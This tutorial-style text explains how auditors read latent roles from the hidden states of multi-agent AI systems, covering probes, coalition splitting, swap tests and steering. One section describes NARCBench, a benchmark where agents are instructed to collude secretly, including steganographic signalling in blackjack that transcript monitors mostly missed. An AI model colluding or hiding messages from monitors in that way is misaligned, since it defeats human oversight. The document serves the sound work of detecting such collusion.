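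A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one hidden state per token. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on agents that exchange hidden states instead of text, describes these states as holding the model's intermediate reasoning, including the effect of attention to earlier text. The state at the end of an agent's message can therefore reflect its instructions, its teammates' messages and its own plans. Reading a role from that state is difficult mainly because these sources are hard to tell apart.

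### Fitting a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. Suppose four language-model agents write software together, and an auditor wants to know which are drafting and which are checking.

1. *Collect.* The auditor runs the team on many tasks and saves one hidden state per turn, always from the same layer and the same point in the text. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used the last token of each agent's public message and five layers near the middle of the model.
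2. *Label.* Each saved state gets a label, here "drafting" or "checking".
3. *Fit.* A program looks for weights that separate the two sets of states.
4. *Test.* The auditor tries the probe on new kinds of task. Rose and colleagues had scenarios from 17 domains, including medicine and finance, and tested on each domain in turn after training on the other 16.

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

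$$P(\text{checking}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and this direction is a candidate latent role. The further a state lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies it as "checking".

The probe needs to be tested on new tasks because it has so many weights. If the auditor saved 200 hidden states of 1,024 numbers each, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of them perfectly, even one made by tossing coins, so only its accuracy on states it was not trained on is informative.

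### Three controls

Good accuracy on new tasks can result from information leaking between the training and test records. One check is to shuffle the labels record by record and train again. Without a leak, accuracy on new tasks should then fall to chance.

A harder version shuffles the labels agent by agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 draft while 3 and 4 check. The auditor relabels 1 and 3 as drafters and 2 and 4 as checkers, and keeps these false labels for every task. If the probe still does well on new tasks, it is recognising individual agents, perhaps from the names in their prompts, so its success with the true labels is weak evidence that it detects drafting or checking.

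The auditor should also test the probe on a single agent that does the whole job, drafting at some moments and checking its own work at others. If the probe separates drafting from checking as well as it does in the team, its direction marks an activity that any copy of the model performs. The probe can still be useful for following the work, but this result isn't evidence that the team produced a role.

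Finally, the auditor should delete the text that names the role and recompute the hidden states. Reading the hidden state at a token far from the instruction isn't enough, because attention carries information forward from earlier text. The deletion also has to cover teammates' messages, since "Reviewer, please check this" reveals the role as clearly as a system prompt does. The wording of the agent's own messages can still reveal the role. If a simple classifier that counts words in those messages does as well as the probe, the auditor can rely on the transcript and doesn't need the hidden states.

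### Where the labels come from

Training a probe to read roles from hidden states requires role labels, and there is no good source of them for emergent roles. Labels are reliable when a designer assigned the roles in a prompt, but the probe may then only recover the prompt. For emergent roles, researchers have to derive the labels from behaviour, by clustering the logs or asking a judge, and any mistakes in those labels carry over to the probe.

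If the labels are wrong for 10% of the records, a probe that tracked the true roles perfectly would agree with the labels only 90% of the time. A probe that agreed 97% of the time would be wrong about the true roles in at least 7% of the records. A score above 90% therefore means that the probe has learned some of the labeller's mistakes. For example, if a clustering method wrongly labelled warehouse robot D "idle", a probe trained on that label might still find a very clear direction for idleness.

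Probing is also circular when the labels and the hidden states come from the same text. If an agent has just written "I checked the file and found two bugs", its hidden state will reflect that sentence, and a judge will label the turn "checking" because of it. The probe then recovers information that was already in the transcript.

An auditor can reduce this problem by saving the hidden state before an agent acts and taking the label from what the agent does several turns later. If a probe trained this way predicts later behaviour better than the agent's past actions do, it adds information that the log did not already provide. This timing doesn't correct bad labels, though, and showing that the probe's direction in the hidden state causes the behaviour still requires an intervention.

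### Distinct roles in redundant agents

Agents' roles can be recovered almost perfectly from their hidden states even when the agents divide very little of the work among themselves. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, examined four agents that pass hidden states to one another instead of writing messages. The researchers tested them on mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and code generation. They recovered each agent's role from its hidden states with near-perfect accuracy, and a linear boundary separated the tasks almost as cleanly.

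But the agents were highly redundant, meaning that their hidden states held largely the same information. This is consistent with the first result, because telling four equally common roles apart takes only 2 bits and a hidden state can hold far more. Similarly, a reader could tell apart four copies of one report by the different names on their covers, even though the text inside was identical. An auditor who measured only the accuracy of a role probe could therefore miss a functional collapse.

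Information about whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle layers, and this signal was equally present in the single-agent baseline. The researchers therefore attribute it to the underlying model rather than to the team's progress towards a solution. They conclude that the apparent richness of the exchange reflects the model's own geometry more than learned coordination.

It is unclear from the ICML study's abstract whether a designer assigned the four roles. Some systems that exchange hidden states need no training as a team, such as LatentMAS, which Zou, Yang and colleagues present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Copies of one model in such a team differ only in their prompts, their place in the order and the states they receive. If the four agents in the ICML study worked this way, the near-perfect probe may have recovered only the set-up. The result is good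 evidence that hidden states can identify agents, but it shouldn't yet count as evidence of emergent roles.

### Splitting a team without labels

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for *coalitions* without using role labels. A coalition is a subgroup of agents whose hidden states share more information with one another than with the rest of the team. They estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents over many samples. They then use these estimates to weight the links in a graph of the agents, and look for the best place to cut the graph in two.

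Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.6 bits, agents 3 and 4 share 0.6 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. Cutting the weakest links sounds right, but this simple rule tends to detach a single loosely connected agent. Berg and colleagues therefore use the normalised cut, which divides the weight of the severed links by the total weight attached to each side:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}.$$

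Separating agents {1, 2} from {3, 4} cuts four links with a total weight of 0.4 bits. Each side has a volume of 1.6, so the normalised cut is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detaching agent 1 alone would give a normalised cut of 1.33.

Trying every possible split takes too long for large teams, so the program uses a shortcut. It puts the mutual information values into a matrix *M* and each agent's total into a diagonal matrix *D*, and computes

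$$L=I-D^{-1/2}MD^{-1/2}.$$

An *eigenvector* of *L* is a list of numbers that *L* only rescales, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The *Fiedler vector* is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. It gives each agent one number, and strongly linked agents tend to get similar numbers. Agents with negative numbers form one group and the rest form the other. In the example, the Fiedler vector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the right split.

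The method always splits the team into two groups, even when the team has no such division. If every pair of agents shares the same amount of mutual information, three eigenvectors have the same second-ranked eigenvalue, and small estimation errors determine which group each agent is put in. Berg and colleagues therefore also compute the ratio of the average mutual information within the groups to the average between them. This ratio is 6 in the example and 1 for a uniform team, and they advise against reading much into a split when the ratio is close to 1.

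### One small model reading about teams

The language-model experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The "agents" were the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave in a written prompt. Berg and colleagues took the hidden state at each name from layer 14 of 28, for 200 prompts at a time. They repeated everything with five random seeds, each producing a new set of prompts. No agents interacted, so the experiments concern how one model represents a description of a team.

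In one test, the prompts never mentioned teams but described Alice and Bob working on a report together while Carol shared data with Dave. The Fiedler split recovered the implied pairs in all five seeds. When the prompts described all four people interacting equally, so that there were no pairs to find, it produced that split in none of the five. In a reassignment test, the prompts described two teams that had exchanged members, and the split matched the new teams rather than the old ones in all five seeds.

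The splits were consistent, but the differences behind them were small. The ratio of shared information within the implied pairs to that across them was 1.075, compared with 1.009 when everyone interacted equally. By the paper's guidance, a single split with a ratio of 1.075 would deserve little trust, so the evidence comes mainly from the splits' consistency. Estimation error may partly explain the low ratio. The program sorted each value into 8 bins, which gives 64 combinations per pair of values and only about three prompts for each combination. Sparse data inflates the estimates, as in Riedl's short guessing games, and adding a similar amount to every pair pulls the ratio towards 1.

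Proximity in the text could also contribute, because members of a pair appear close together in the example sentences that Berg and colleagues give for these tests. They randomised the names and, in the prompts with explicit teams, which team came first, but neither step separates teammates in the text.

When a prompt labelled Alice and Bob as teammates but described Alice working closely with Carol, the split followed the labels in all five seeds. Without labels, the split grouped Alice with Carol in all five. Berg and colleagues conclude that labels dominate in the model's representations, but the order of the text might produce the same result. A model of this type computes each hidden state from the text up to that point. If the program read each name where it first appeared, in a sentence about the teams, later sentences about who worked with whom could not affect that name's hidden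 state. The published method does not specify which mention the program used.

The split without labels put Bob and Dave on the same side, even though each worked alone in that scenario, because a two-way split has to assign everyone to one of two sides. An auditor who read each side as a coalition would report a partnership between two people who never interacted. The split can suggest who belongs together, but auditors can't identify roles from it because it doesn't show what anyone does.

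### What the coalition method recovers

Berg and colleagues also tested twelve reinforcement-learning agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Repeatedly splitting the agents recovered all six pairs in all five training runs, and the first split separated one whole group from the rest in four of the five runs. When two agents swapped groups during training, the split changed to match the new groups in every run, even though the reward soon returned to its previous level.

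For comparison, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule acted alike 98.4% of the time, and clustering by action separated the three groups perfectly. The hidden-state method found no meaningful boundary, with a ratio of 1.01. They take this as evidence that their method detects real coupling, whereas behavioural clustering gives false positives when agents merely act alike.

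A simpler explanation, which follows from the paper's design but is not in the paper, is that the method recovered which agents had received the same inputs. The agents had no memory and exchanged no messages, so at any point in training, an agent's hidden state depended only on its current input. Members of a group received the same target, members of a pair also shared a second one, and agents in different groups shared no inputs. Any mutual information between hidden states therefore had to come from the shared targets, and even untrained networks could show the groups. In the comparison, every agent received its own random input, which made the hidden states independent whatever the agents had learned. When Berg and colleagues gave those agents the same inputs, the groups reappeared.

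Knowing which agents work from the same information is still useful. In a language-model team, it might reveal that two agents are reading the same private file. But agents with the same information can have different functional roles, and the method cannot distinguish shared input from direct influence. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the method to flag groups for closer inspection.

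### Combining probes across a team

Rose and colleagues looked for one particular role, that of colluder. In their benchmark, NARCBench, four language-model agents work together, and in half the runs two of them have instructions to steer the outcome secretly. A linear probe learns to separate colluders from honest agents and gives each agent a score. Because the auditor doesn't know who might be colluding, the program then combines information from the whole team in one of five ways:

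- *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score.
- *Deception Split* subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- *Asymmetry Probe* feeds the variance, range, split and mean of the scores to another classifier.
- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents' hidden states.
- *Sorted Concatenation* joins the four hidden states in order of score, compresses them and classifies the result.

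If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the Deception Split is the mean of the two highest minus the mean of the two lowest, or 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. Rose and colleagues show that this measure is equivalent to a standard likelihood-ratio test when the scores are independent and normally distributed and both colluders' scores rise by the same amount. With a standard deviation of 1, these scores are about four times as likely under the best-fitting pair of colluders as under no collusion. Because the split always subtracts the lowest scores from the highest, it is never negative, even for honest teams, so the auditor has to set the alarm threshold using honest runs.

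Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee votes (Core) and then applied them unchanged to other settings. Transfer contains six types of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. In Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. Verdict, based on other researchers' environment, contains no instruction to collude. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

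| Method | Core | Transfer | Stego | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The blackjack result is striking because collusion is so hard to detect from the transcripts. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of committee collusion, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs. But the probes would be less useful in practice than their average scores in Transfer suggest. With Llama-3.1-70B and a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusive ones. With gpt-oss-20b, Peak Suspicion scored 0.12 on one type of scenario, meaning honest runs nearly always looked more suspicious than collusive ones. In teams of eight,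 the Transfer scores for Qwen3-32B ranged from 0.42 to 0.74.

The label problem affects both halves of the table. In the NARCBench settings, an instruction assigned the role. Rose and colleagues gave all agents identical user prompts in Transfer and Stego, but each hidden state was still computed from text that included the agent's system prompt. As a control, they trained a null probe on a random split of honest agents, and it scored near chance. This rules out the possibility that a probe could separate any two sets of agents. However, no honest agent had been instructed to collude, so the control cannot show whether the main probe was detecting that instruction.

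Verdict removes the instruction and makes the labels uncertain. Two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a fault in the character count stops them from sending enough information for a proper check, and sometimes they accept the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and another language model found that the agents had stated the coordination in only 2 of them. This suggests that people who monitor transcripts could miss collusion, but the count is far from certain. Rose and colleagues say that further analysis is needed to separate deliberate collusion from poor judgement. They also counted rounds in which at least one agent colluded, although their formal definition requires a group of at least two.

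The weak scores on Verdict could therefore mean that the probes miss emergent collusion, or that many of the 229 rounds contain none. The three methods that rely only on the probe's scores did no better than guessing. The two that use whole hidden states did somewhat better, so the hidden states in these rounds probably differ from those in the others, though perhaps not in the direction that instructed colluders share.

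### Roles that appear during training

A probe can only find a role that somebody thought to label. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a *sparse autoencoder* to look for patterns nobody had specified. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

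$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in *z*, so the network has to represent each state with a few active entries. These entries are called *features*, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles. But a person or another model still has to read the passages that activate a feature and describe what they have in common.

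Yan and colleagues studied a language model, Qwen3-235B, as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The features came from an autoencoder for a different model, Gemma 3 27B, which processed the transcripts afterwards. They therefore describe how Gemma represents the player's text, which is evidence about the player's behavioural and declared roles but not direct evidence of a latent role inside it. However, an auditor can use this method without access to the agent's own network.

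The autoencoder had about 262,000 features. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each was active in the player's own output and looked for those whose activity rose or fell over 25 training steps. A language model then described the best candidates and grouped similar ones into "meta-features". One group of four captured an imperial persona, in which the player referred to Napoleon, used royal titles and talked of empire. The features for empire and titles rose sharply at step 13. Keyword counts in the player's messages followed the same trend, so the pattern appeared in the text as well as in Gemma's hidden states.

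The player was rewarded for territory, with a small bonus for sending messages and a penalty for misusing tools. No reward term involved emperors, so the persona appears to be an emergent declared role. The rise of the feature does not show whether the player also behaved differently when it spoke as an emperor.

The same study shows that a probe can be accurate while relying on very few features. Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 20 features to distinguish this successful training run from a failed one. The probe became nearly perfect after step 9, but almost all of the signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the player correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game.

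People liked the features more than they could use them. Three experts who had worked on the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses about how the player changed, without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored each hypothesis 1 or 0 on whether it was helpful, and again on whether they could apply it unambiguously to new examples.

| Source of the hypothesis | Helpful | Interpretable |
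|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In a second study, 32 volunteers saw pairs of short passages and were asked which came from later in training. They were right 48% of the time without help and 83% of the time with the imperial persona as a hint. Of the 12 hypotheses drawn from the autoencoder, 7 improved accuracy and 5 reduced it. The experts had rated the 6 hypotheses from summaries highest, but only 1 of them improved accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because summaries describe long-term strategy, which a short passage can't show.

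The 83% figure should be treated with caution. The 277 responses were split across 18 hypotheses, with and without hints, so each hypothesis had only about eight hinted answers. Yan and colleagues also chose passages in which the relevant feature was active, so volunteers looking for the emperor persona were likely to find it. An auditor reading ordinary transcripts would often see no sign of it. Even in the study, several of the pairs used to test another pattern, the use of foreign languages, contained no example of the behaviour, and the hint lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points.

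## Testing whether latent roles match behaviour

An auditor who has found a candidate latent role still has to connect it with what the agent does. To do this, the auditor measures how often the latent role and the behaviour agree, then changes the latent role to see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Why a role vector has no meaning by itself

Suppose robot A's role vector is (2, −1), and a unit in the next network multiplies the two numbers by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2. If we flip the sign of the first coordinate for every robot, and the sign of every weight that multiplies it, A's vector becomes (−2, −1) and the unit computes (−3) × (−2) + 4 × (−1) = 2. Every later calculation uses the same number as before, so every robot acts as it did. But an auditor who had taken a positive first coordinate to mean fetching would now be wrong about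 A.

The same argument works for any change of coordinates that somebody can undo. Let *z* be the role vector, and let the next network begin by computing *Wz* + *b*, with weights *W* and constants *b*. Take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace *z* with $z'=Qz$ and replace *W* with $W'=WQ^{-1}$. Then

$$W'z'+b=WQ^{-1}Qz+b=Wz+b.$$

Reordering, sign flips, rotation and stretching are all changes of this kind.

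The mutual information between the role vector *z* and the robot's job *T* also stays the same. Transforming *z* cannot add information about *T*, so $I(Qz;T)\le I(z;T)$. The reverse inequality also holds because $Q^{-1}$ turns *Qz* back into *z*, so the two are equal.

Distances between vectors can change without any change in behaviour. Suppose A's vector is (0, 0), C's is (1, 0) and D's is (0, 3). A is closer to C than to D. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves C to (10, 0), so A is now closer to D. If the weights are adjusted to compensate, all three robots act exactly as before, but a clustering method might group them differently. Closeness between two vectors is therefore weak evidence of a shared role until someone has compared the vectors with behaviour.

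### Agreement and disagreement

For any two robots, the latent roles may be similar or different, and so may the behaviour. Each combination has at least one ordinary cause:

| | Similar behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar latent roles** | Both robots do the same job in similar surroundings | The action also depends on something else, such as the robot's memory |
| **Different latent roles** | The next network ignores the difference, or no situation has brought it out yet | The role vector steers the robots, or their observations drive both the vector and the action |

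C and D have similar latent roles and different behaviour, a mismatch that an auditor can see by setting the vectors beside the log.

Robots are harder to judge when their vectors differ but they act alike. Suppose A and B have very different vectors, yet both have fetched goods in the same way all month. If the auditor has the weights and finds that $W(z_A-z_B)=0$, the next network receives the same input from either vector, so this difference cannot affect its output. If the result isn't zero, the robots might act differently in a situation that hasn't come up. For instance, if a charging station fails, A might queue while B looks for another.

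If two robots have acted alike in *n* independent situations, an auditor can be 95% confident that they would differ in no more than about 3/*n* of situations like those, or 1% after 300 tests. This bound does not apply to new kinds of situation, so simulating one failed charging station may reveal more than simulating another hundred ordinary shifts.

### Measuring the agreement

Suppose an auditor has records of 100 robot-hours. A clustering program sorts the role vectors into two latent groups, one per robot-hour. A person who hasn't seen the vectors watches the video and labels each hour "fetching" or "clearing". The invented results are:

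| | Labelled fetching | Labelled clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Latent group 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Latent group 2 | 5 | 45 |

If group 1 stands for fetching, the latent groups and the human labels agree in 90 hours out of 100. However, some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each group and each label covers half the hours, so random pairing would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which El Kandoussi used to compare model judges, corrects for this:

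$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.80.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when one job is rare. If the four cells held 90, 5, 5 and 0 hours, agreement would still be 90%, but no hour of clearing would be in the matching latent group. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be −0.05.

The adjusted Rand index, which Liu and colleagues used to compare repeated clusterings, does not require anyone to decide which group stands for which job. It counts pairs of robot-hours. The 100 hours form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,450 share a latent group and 2,450 share a human label. In 2,000 pairs, the two hours share both. Shuffling the labels would leave about 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950 = 1,213 such pairs, so

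$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{2000-1213}{2450-1213}=0.64.$$

The index is lower than kappa because one misplaced hour makes many pairs disagree. With two equal groups and plenty of data, it is close to the square of kappa. Swapping the numbers of the two latent groups would change the agreement to 10% and kappa to −0.80, but the index would stay at 0.64. An auditor who reports kappa should therefore match groups to jobs on one part of the log and measure agreement on another.

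All three figures can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 100 hours come from only four robots. If each robot kept the same job and latent group throughout, the table would in effect contain four cases. There are three ways to split four robots into two pairs, so a random split would match the human labels a third of the time. The most informative hours are those just before and after a robot changes jobs. If its latent group changes at the same time, a fixed difference between the robots can't explain the agreement.

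### Swapping the role vectors

High agreement still doesn't show whether the vector affects the job. To find out, the auditor can run a *swap test*:

1. Choose recorded moments at which a robot's next turn reveals its job, for example with a shelf of ordered goods on its left and a fallen box on its right.
2. Hold the robot's observation and memory fixed, and run its network with its own role vector.
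3. Run the network again with a vector from a robot in the other latent group.
4. Count how often the robot turns towards the job that goes with the borrowed vector.

If this happens in 88 cases out of 100, the vector steers the robots' behaviour. If it happens in only 12, the observation probably drives both the vector and the action. A fallen box nearby would then produce a "clearing" vector and make the robot turn towards the box, but the vector wouldn't cause the turn. The original 90% agreement could occur in either case.

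The two numbers can be judged against the agreement table, where behaviour departed from the robots' own latent group in 10 of the 100 hours. If the test moments resemble those hours, a network that did not use the vector would still seem to follow a borrowed one about 10 times in 100, and a network that depended entirely on the vector would follow it about 90 times. Both numbers are therefore close to these extremes, while a number near 50 would suggest that the vector and something else both control behaviour.

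An operator can read a robot's job from the vector in either case and be right 90% of the time. But if the swap test gives 12, overwriting the vector won't reassign the robot. The swap test's result doesn't depend on how training arranged the coordinates. After a relabelling, C's vector enters the network as $W'(Qz_C)=Wz_C$, so putting it into A has the same effect as before.

The test needs controls, because any change to a network's internal numbers might disturb it. Swapping vectors between two robots in the same latent group should change little, and so should adding a random change of the same size. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used a similar check on a language model, though not for roles. The researchers overwrote part of the model's hidden state in a small set of directions they had linked to a concept, then repeated the change with the same number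 of random directions and with directions from an unrelated task. They found that control over the model's behaviour was concentrated in the concept's directions.

A swap affects one decision. In a *clamp test*, the auditor holds the vector at one value for a whole shift in the simulator while everything else runs normally. This shows whether the effect lasts once the robot's own actions have changed what it sees. In an *ablation*, the auditor removes the role information, for example by replacing every vector with the team's average.

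### Concepts that people can read and change

Researchers ran interventions of this kind on teams in 2022 and 2023, using networks with named internal values. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced policies that let an expert inspect these values while the agents ran and correct any that were wrong. These corrections partly made up for the differences between a simulator and real robots.

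Grupen's capture-the-flag experiment belongs to the same line of work. In his design, one part of the network estimates the concepts and another part chooses the action from these estimates alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{RL}+\lambda\mathcal L_C,$$

where $\mathcal L_{RL}$ depends on the reward, $\mathcal L_C$ measures the error in the concept estimates and λ sets how much that error counts. Policies with λ of 0.5 or less earned as much reward as ordinary ones. Higher values eventually ruined performance, because training improved the concepts at the expense of the task.

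Grupen trained ten policies for a cooking game in which agents fetch tomatoes, fill a pot and deliver soup. He tested each policy on 100 episodes with each of five random seeds, and overwrote every concept an agent had about its teammate. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the agents could work together or separately. In one pair, one agent handled the tomatoes while the other carried dishes, and overwriting the concepts made their reward collapse. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and overwriting the concepts did not hurt their reward. Counting finished soups would not have distinguished these two arrangements.

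He then overwrote the concepts one at a time for the pairs that did coordinate. Only the estimate of which way the teammate was facing mattered. When he trained new policies without that concept, the agents relied instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. The signal the agents used to coordinate was specific to the training set-up, so an auditor could not assume that another team would use it.

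To find idle agents, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself. The reward fell sharply for a pair in which both agents contributed, did not change for a pair in which one agent never moved, and fell slightly for a pair in which one agent worked while the other shared its workspace.

The idle-agent test could misclassify a robot like D. If D kept standing at the crossing after somebody overwrote its estimates, deliveries would hold steady and D would count as idle, even though the team loses a fifth of its deliveries when D is off the floor. Researchers can test whether the team depends on an agent's presence by removing the agent, since overwriting its internal values only tests whether the team depends on that information.

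Grupen's study of another game shows that the results of an intervention are easy to misread. In Clean Up, agents collect apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a river. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together under intervention, which suggested that the two were coordinating. Grupen then looked for interventions with similar outcomes. He found a strong link between two of Agent 1's concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing, but no link between Agent 1's and Agent 2's concepts of each other.

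The recorded movements showed that Agent 4 cleaned the river and Agent 1 used Agent 4's movements to decide when to go for the new apples. When Grupen disrupted either concept, Agent 1 lost its way and collided with Agent 2. A drop in a teammate's reward after an intervention on an agent therefore doesn't prove that the teammate relied on that agent.

These experiments depended on people choosing the concepts in advance and on a simulator supplying the correct values during training. A network's concept estimates might also carry extra information. Grupen checked for this by replacing all the estimates with the true values, which reduced reward only slightly. The estimates therefore represented roughly what the concepts' names suggested, plus a little extra information.

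### Swapping roles that have no names

In *MARC*, a student project at Stanford University, Kolawole, Kaura and Mudigonda ran a swap test on role vectors without built-in names. Each agent's vector summarised its last 16 observations and actions. At test time, they swapped the agents' vectors just before the vectors reached the part of the network that chooses actions.

In one task, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks and could see one another. The vectors were well separated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but swapping them lowered the score by only 0.17 from about −32. The agents could work out where to go from what they saw.

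The other task was the Switch Riddle. A warden sends one agent at a time into a room with a light bulb, and the team wins if an agent correctly announces that everyone has visited. Each agent sees only whether it is in the room and whether the bulb is on. One way to win is for one agent to count visits while each of the others switches the bulb once. Here the swap lowered the score by an average of 1.95 in teams of three, and one team's score fell from 0.71 to zero or below.

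The contrast supports Kolawole and colleagues' conclusion that separate vectors need not affect behaviour. It is less certain that the vectors in the riddle stood for roles, because swapping them also exchanged the agents' memories of earlier visits. When Kolawole and colleagues let every agent see the visit count, the swap still lowered the score by 2.43. They attribute this to the agents being unable to see who was the counter. But a team that can see the count doesn't need a counter, and a plain network with no role vectors scored 0.70 on that version. The result shows that the trained agents relied on their vectors, but not which part of the contents mattered. Each result is also an average over only three training runs.

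### Steering language models towards a role

In language models, the corresponding test is *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model writes. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, used it on six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. A prompt assigned the roles, so they were not emergent, and each model worked alone. Even so, the study clearly compares how well a vector identifies a role with how well it controls one.

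For each role, they recorded a model's hidden states as it answered a question under the role prompt, and subtracted its hidden states on the same question under its default prompt. They did this 30 times per role and averaged the differences to get the role's vector. Every role answered the same questions, from its own field and from the others', so that a legal role's vector, for example, would not just represent legal subject matter.

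The vectors passed the checks about equally well in both models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a normal level of randomness in the models' output, repeated versions of the same role vector had average cosine similarities above 0.9. Each version was also closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role.

The role vectors' effects on behaviour differed much more between Qwen and Llama than their stability and separation did. Another language model judged whether each answer was coherent and fully in role. Adding the vector without a role prompt raised the share of answers that met both criteria by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by at most 7.0 in Llama. In Qwen, the vector at best matched an ordinary role prompt, and in Llama it did about 20 points worse. An auditor who had checked only stability and separation would have expected similar control over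 both models.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also tested whether the role lasted over 30-turn conversations. It faded no more slowly when they added the vector than when they used a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes earlier research that attributed such fading in prompted personas to the model paying less attention to its instructions. A swap test may therefore give different results on the first and thirtieth messages, so an auditor should repeat it at several points in the conversation.

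A role vector can improve a model's performance without cleanly representing the intended role. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025) reports that steering towards a specialist role could improve results in that field, but that only some of the vectors encoded the intended roles. So if a "chemist" vector improves a model's answers, that is weak evidence that the vector represents the role of chemist.

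Researchers who swap roles in language-model teams have mostly moved whole roles between agents or tasks instead of changing a vector. When Liu and colleagues rotated the roles they had inferred among agents and turns, the average difference in actions between roles was 48 to 60 times the difference between agents in the same role.

However, Liu and colleagues changed the written role instruction and the marker that identifies the role inside the model together. One version of their system used the marker to adjust the model's weights, and the other did not. Knowing the role improved predictions of the next action by almost the same amount in both versions, so the written instruction may have been enough to make actions depend on the role.

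*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) tests a system that learns both a team's roles and the connections between its agents. In each test, either the roles or the connections were replaced with those learned for another subject, while the other stayed unchanged. Replacing the roles did more damage on every dataset except MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Replacing the connections lowered performance by 5.36 points on MuSiQue, compared with an average of 0.42 on the other five datasets. These swaps measure what the team loses, so they are evidence about functional roles. However, a role learned for another subject may also contain the wrong expertise, which could account for some of the damage.

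*Mind Your Own Role* (2026) comes closer to testing latent roles in a team. It looks for role directions in the hidden states of cooperating agents and aims to use them to stop agents from overstepping their roles. The paper favours steering only when an agent's current state calls for it, because constant steering can disturb behaviour that needs no correction. An auditor who clamps a role direction for a whole task may therefore cause damage unrelated to the role.

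### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

Swapping role vectors between robots can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting behaviour may reflect that unfamiliar state rather than the role. This is especially likely with methods such as ROMA, which compute the role vector from the current observation. A vector from another robot may be normal by itself but may never have occurred with this observation in training.

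*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering language models towards common behaviours made their text gradually less coherent, while steering in unusual directions made its quality collapse quickly. Changing only a small group of attention components that govern persona, instead of the whole hidden state, reduced the damage. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) adds that steering can work unevenly across prompts and push a model too far.

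The best way to avoid mistaking a broken policy for a changed role is to predict a specific change in behaviour, rather than check only whether performance gets worse. A robot with a broken policy might stop or drive in circles, but it is unlikely to turn towards the fallen box in 88 cases out of 100. It is harder to tell the two apart from a drop in reward, the main measure for both Grupen and the MARC project. In a swap test, the auditor should therefore keep a separate count of cases where the robot does neither job, and treat the test as failed if that count is high.

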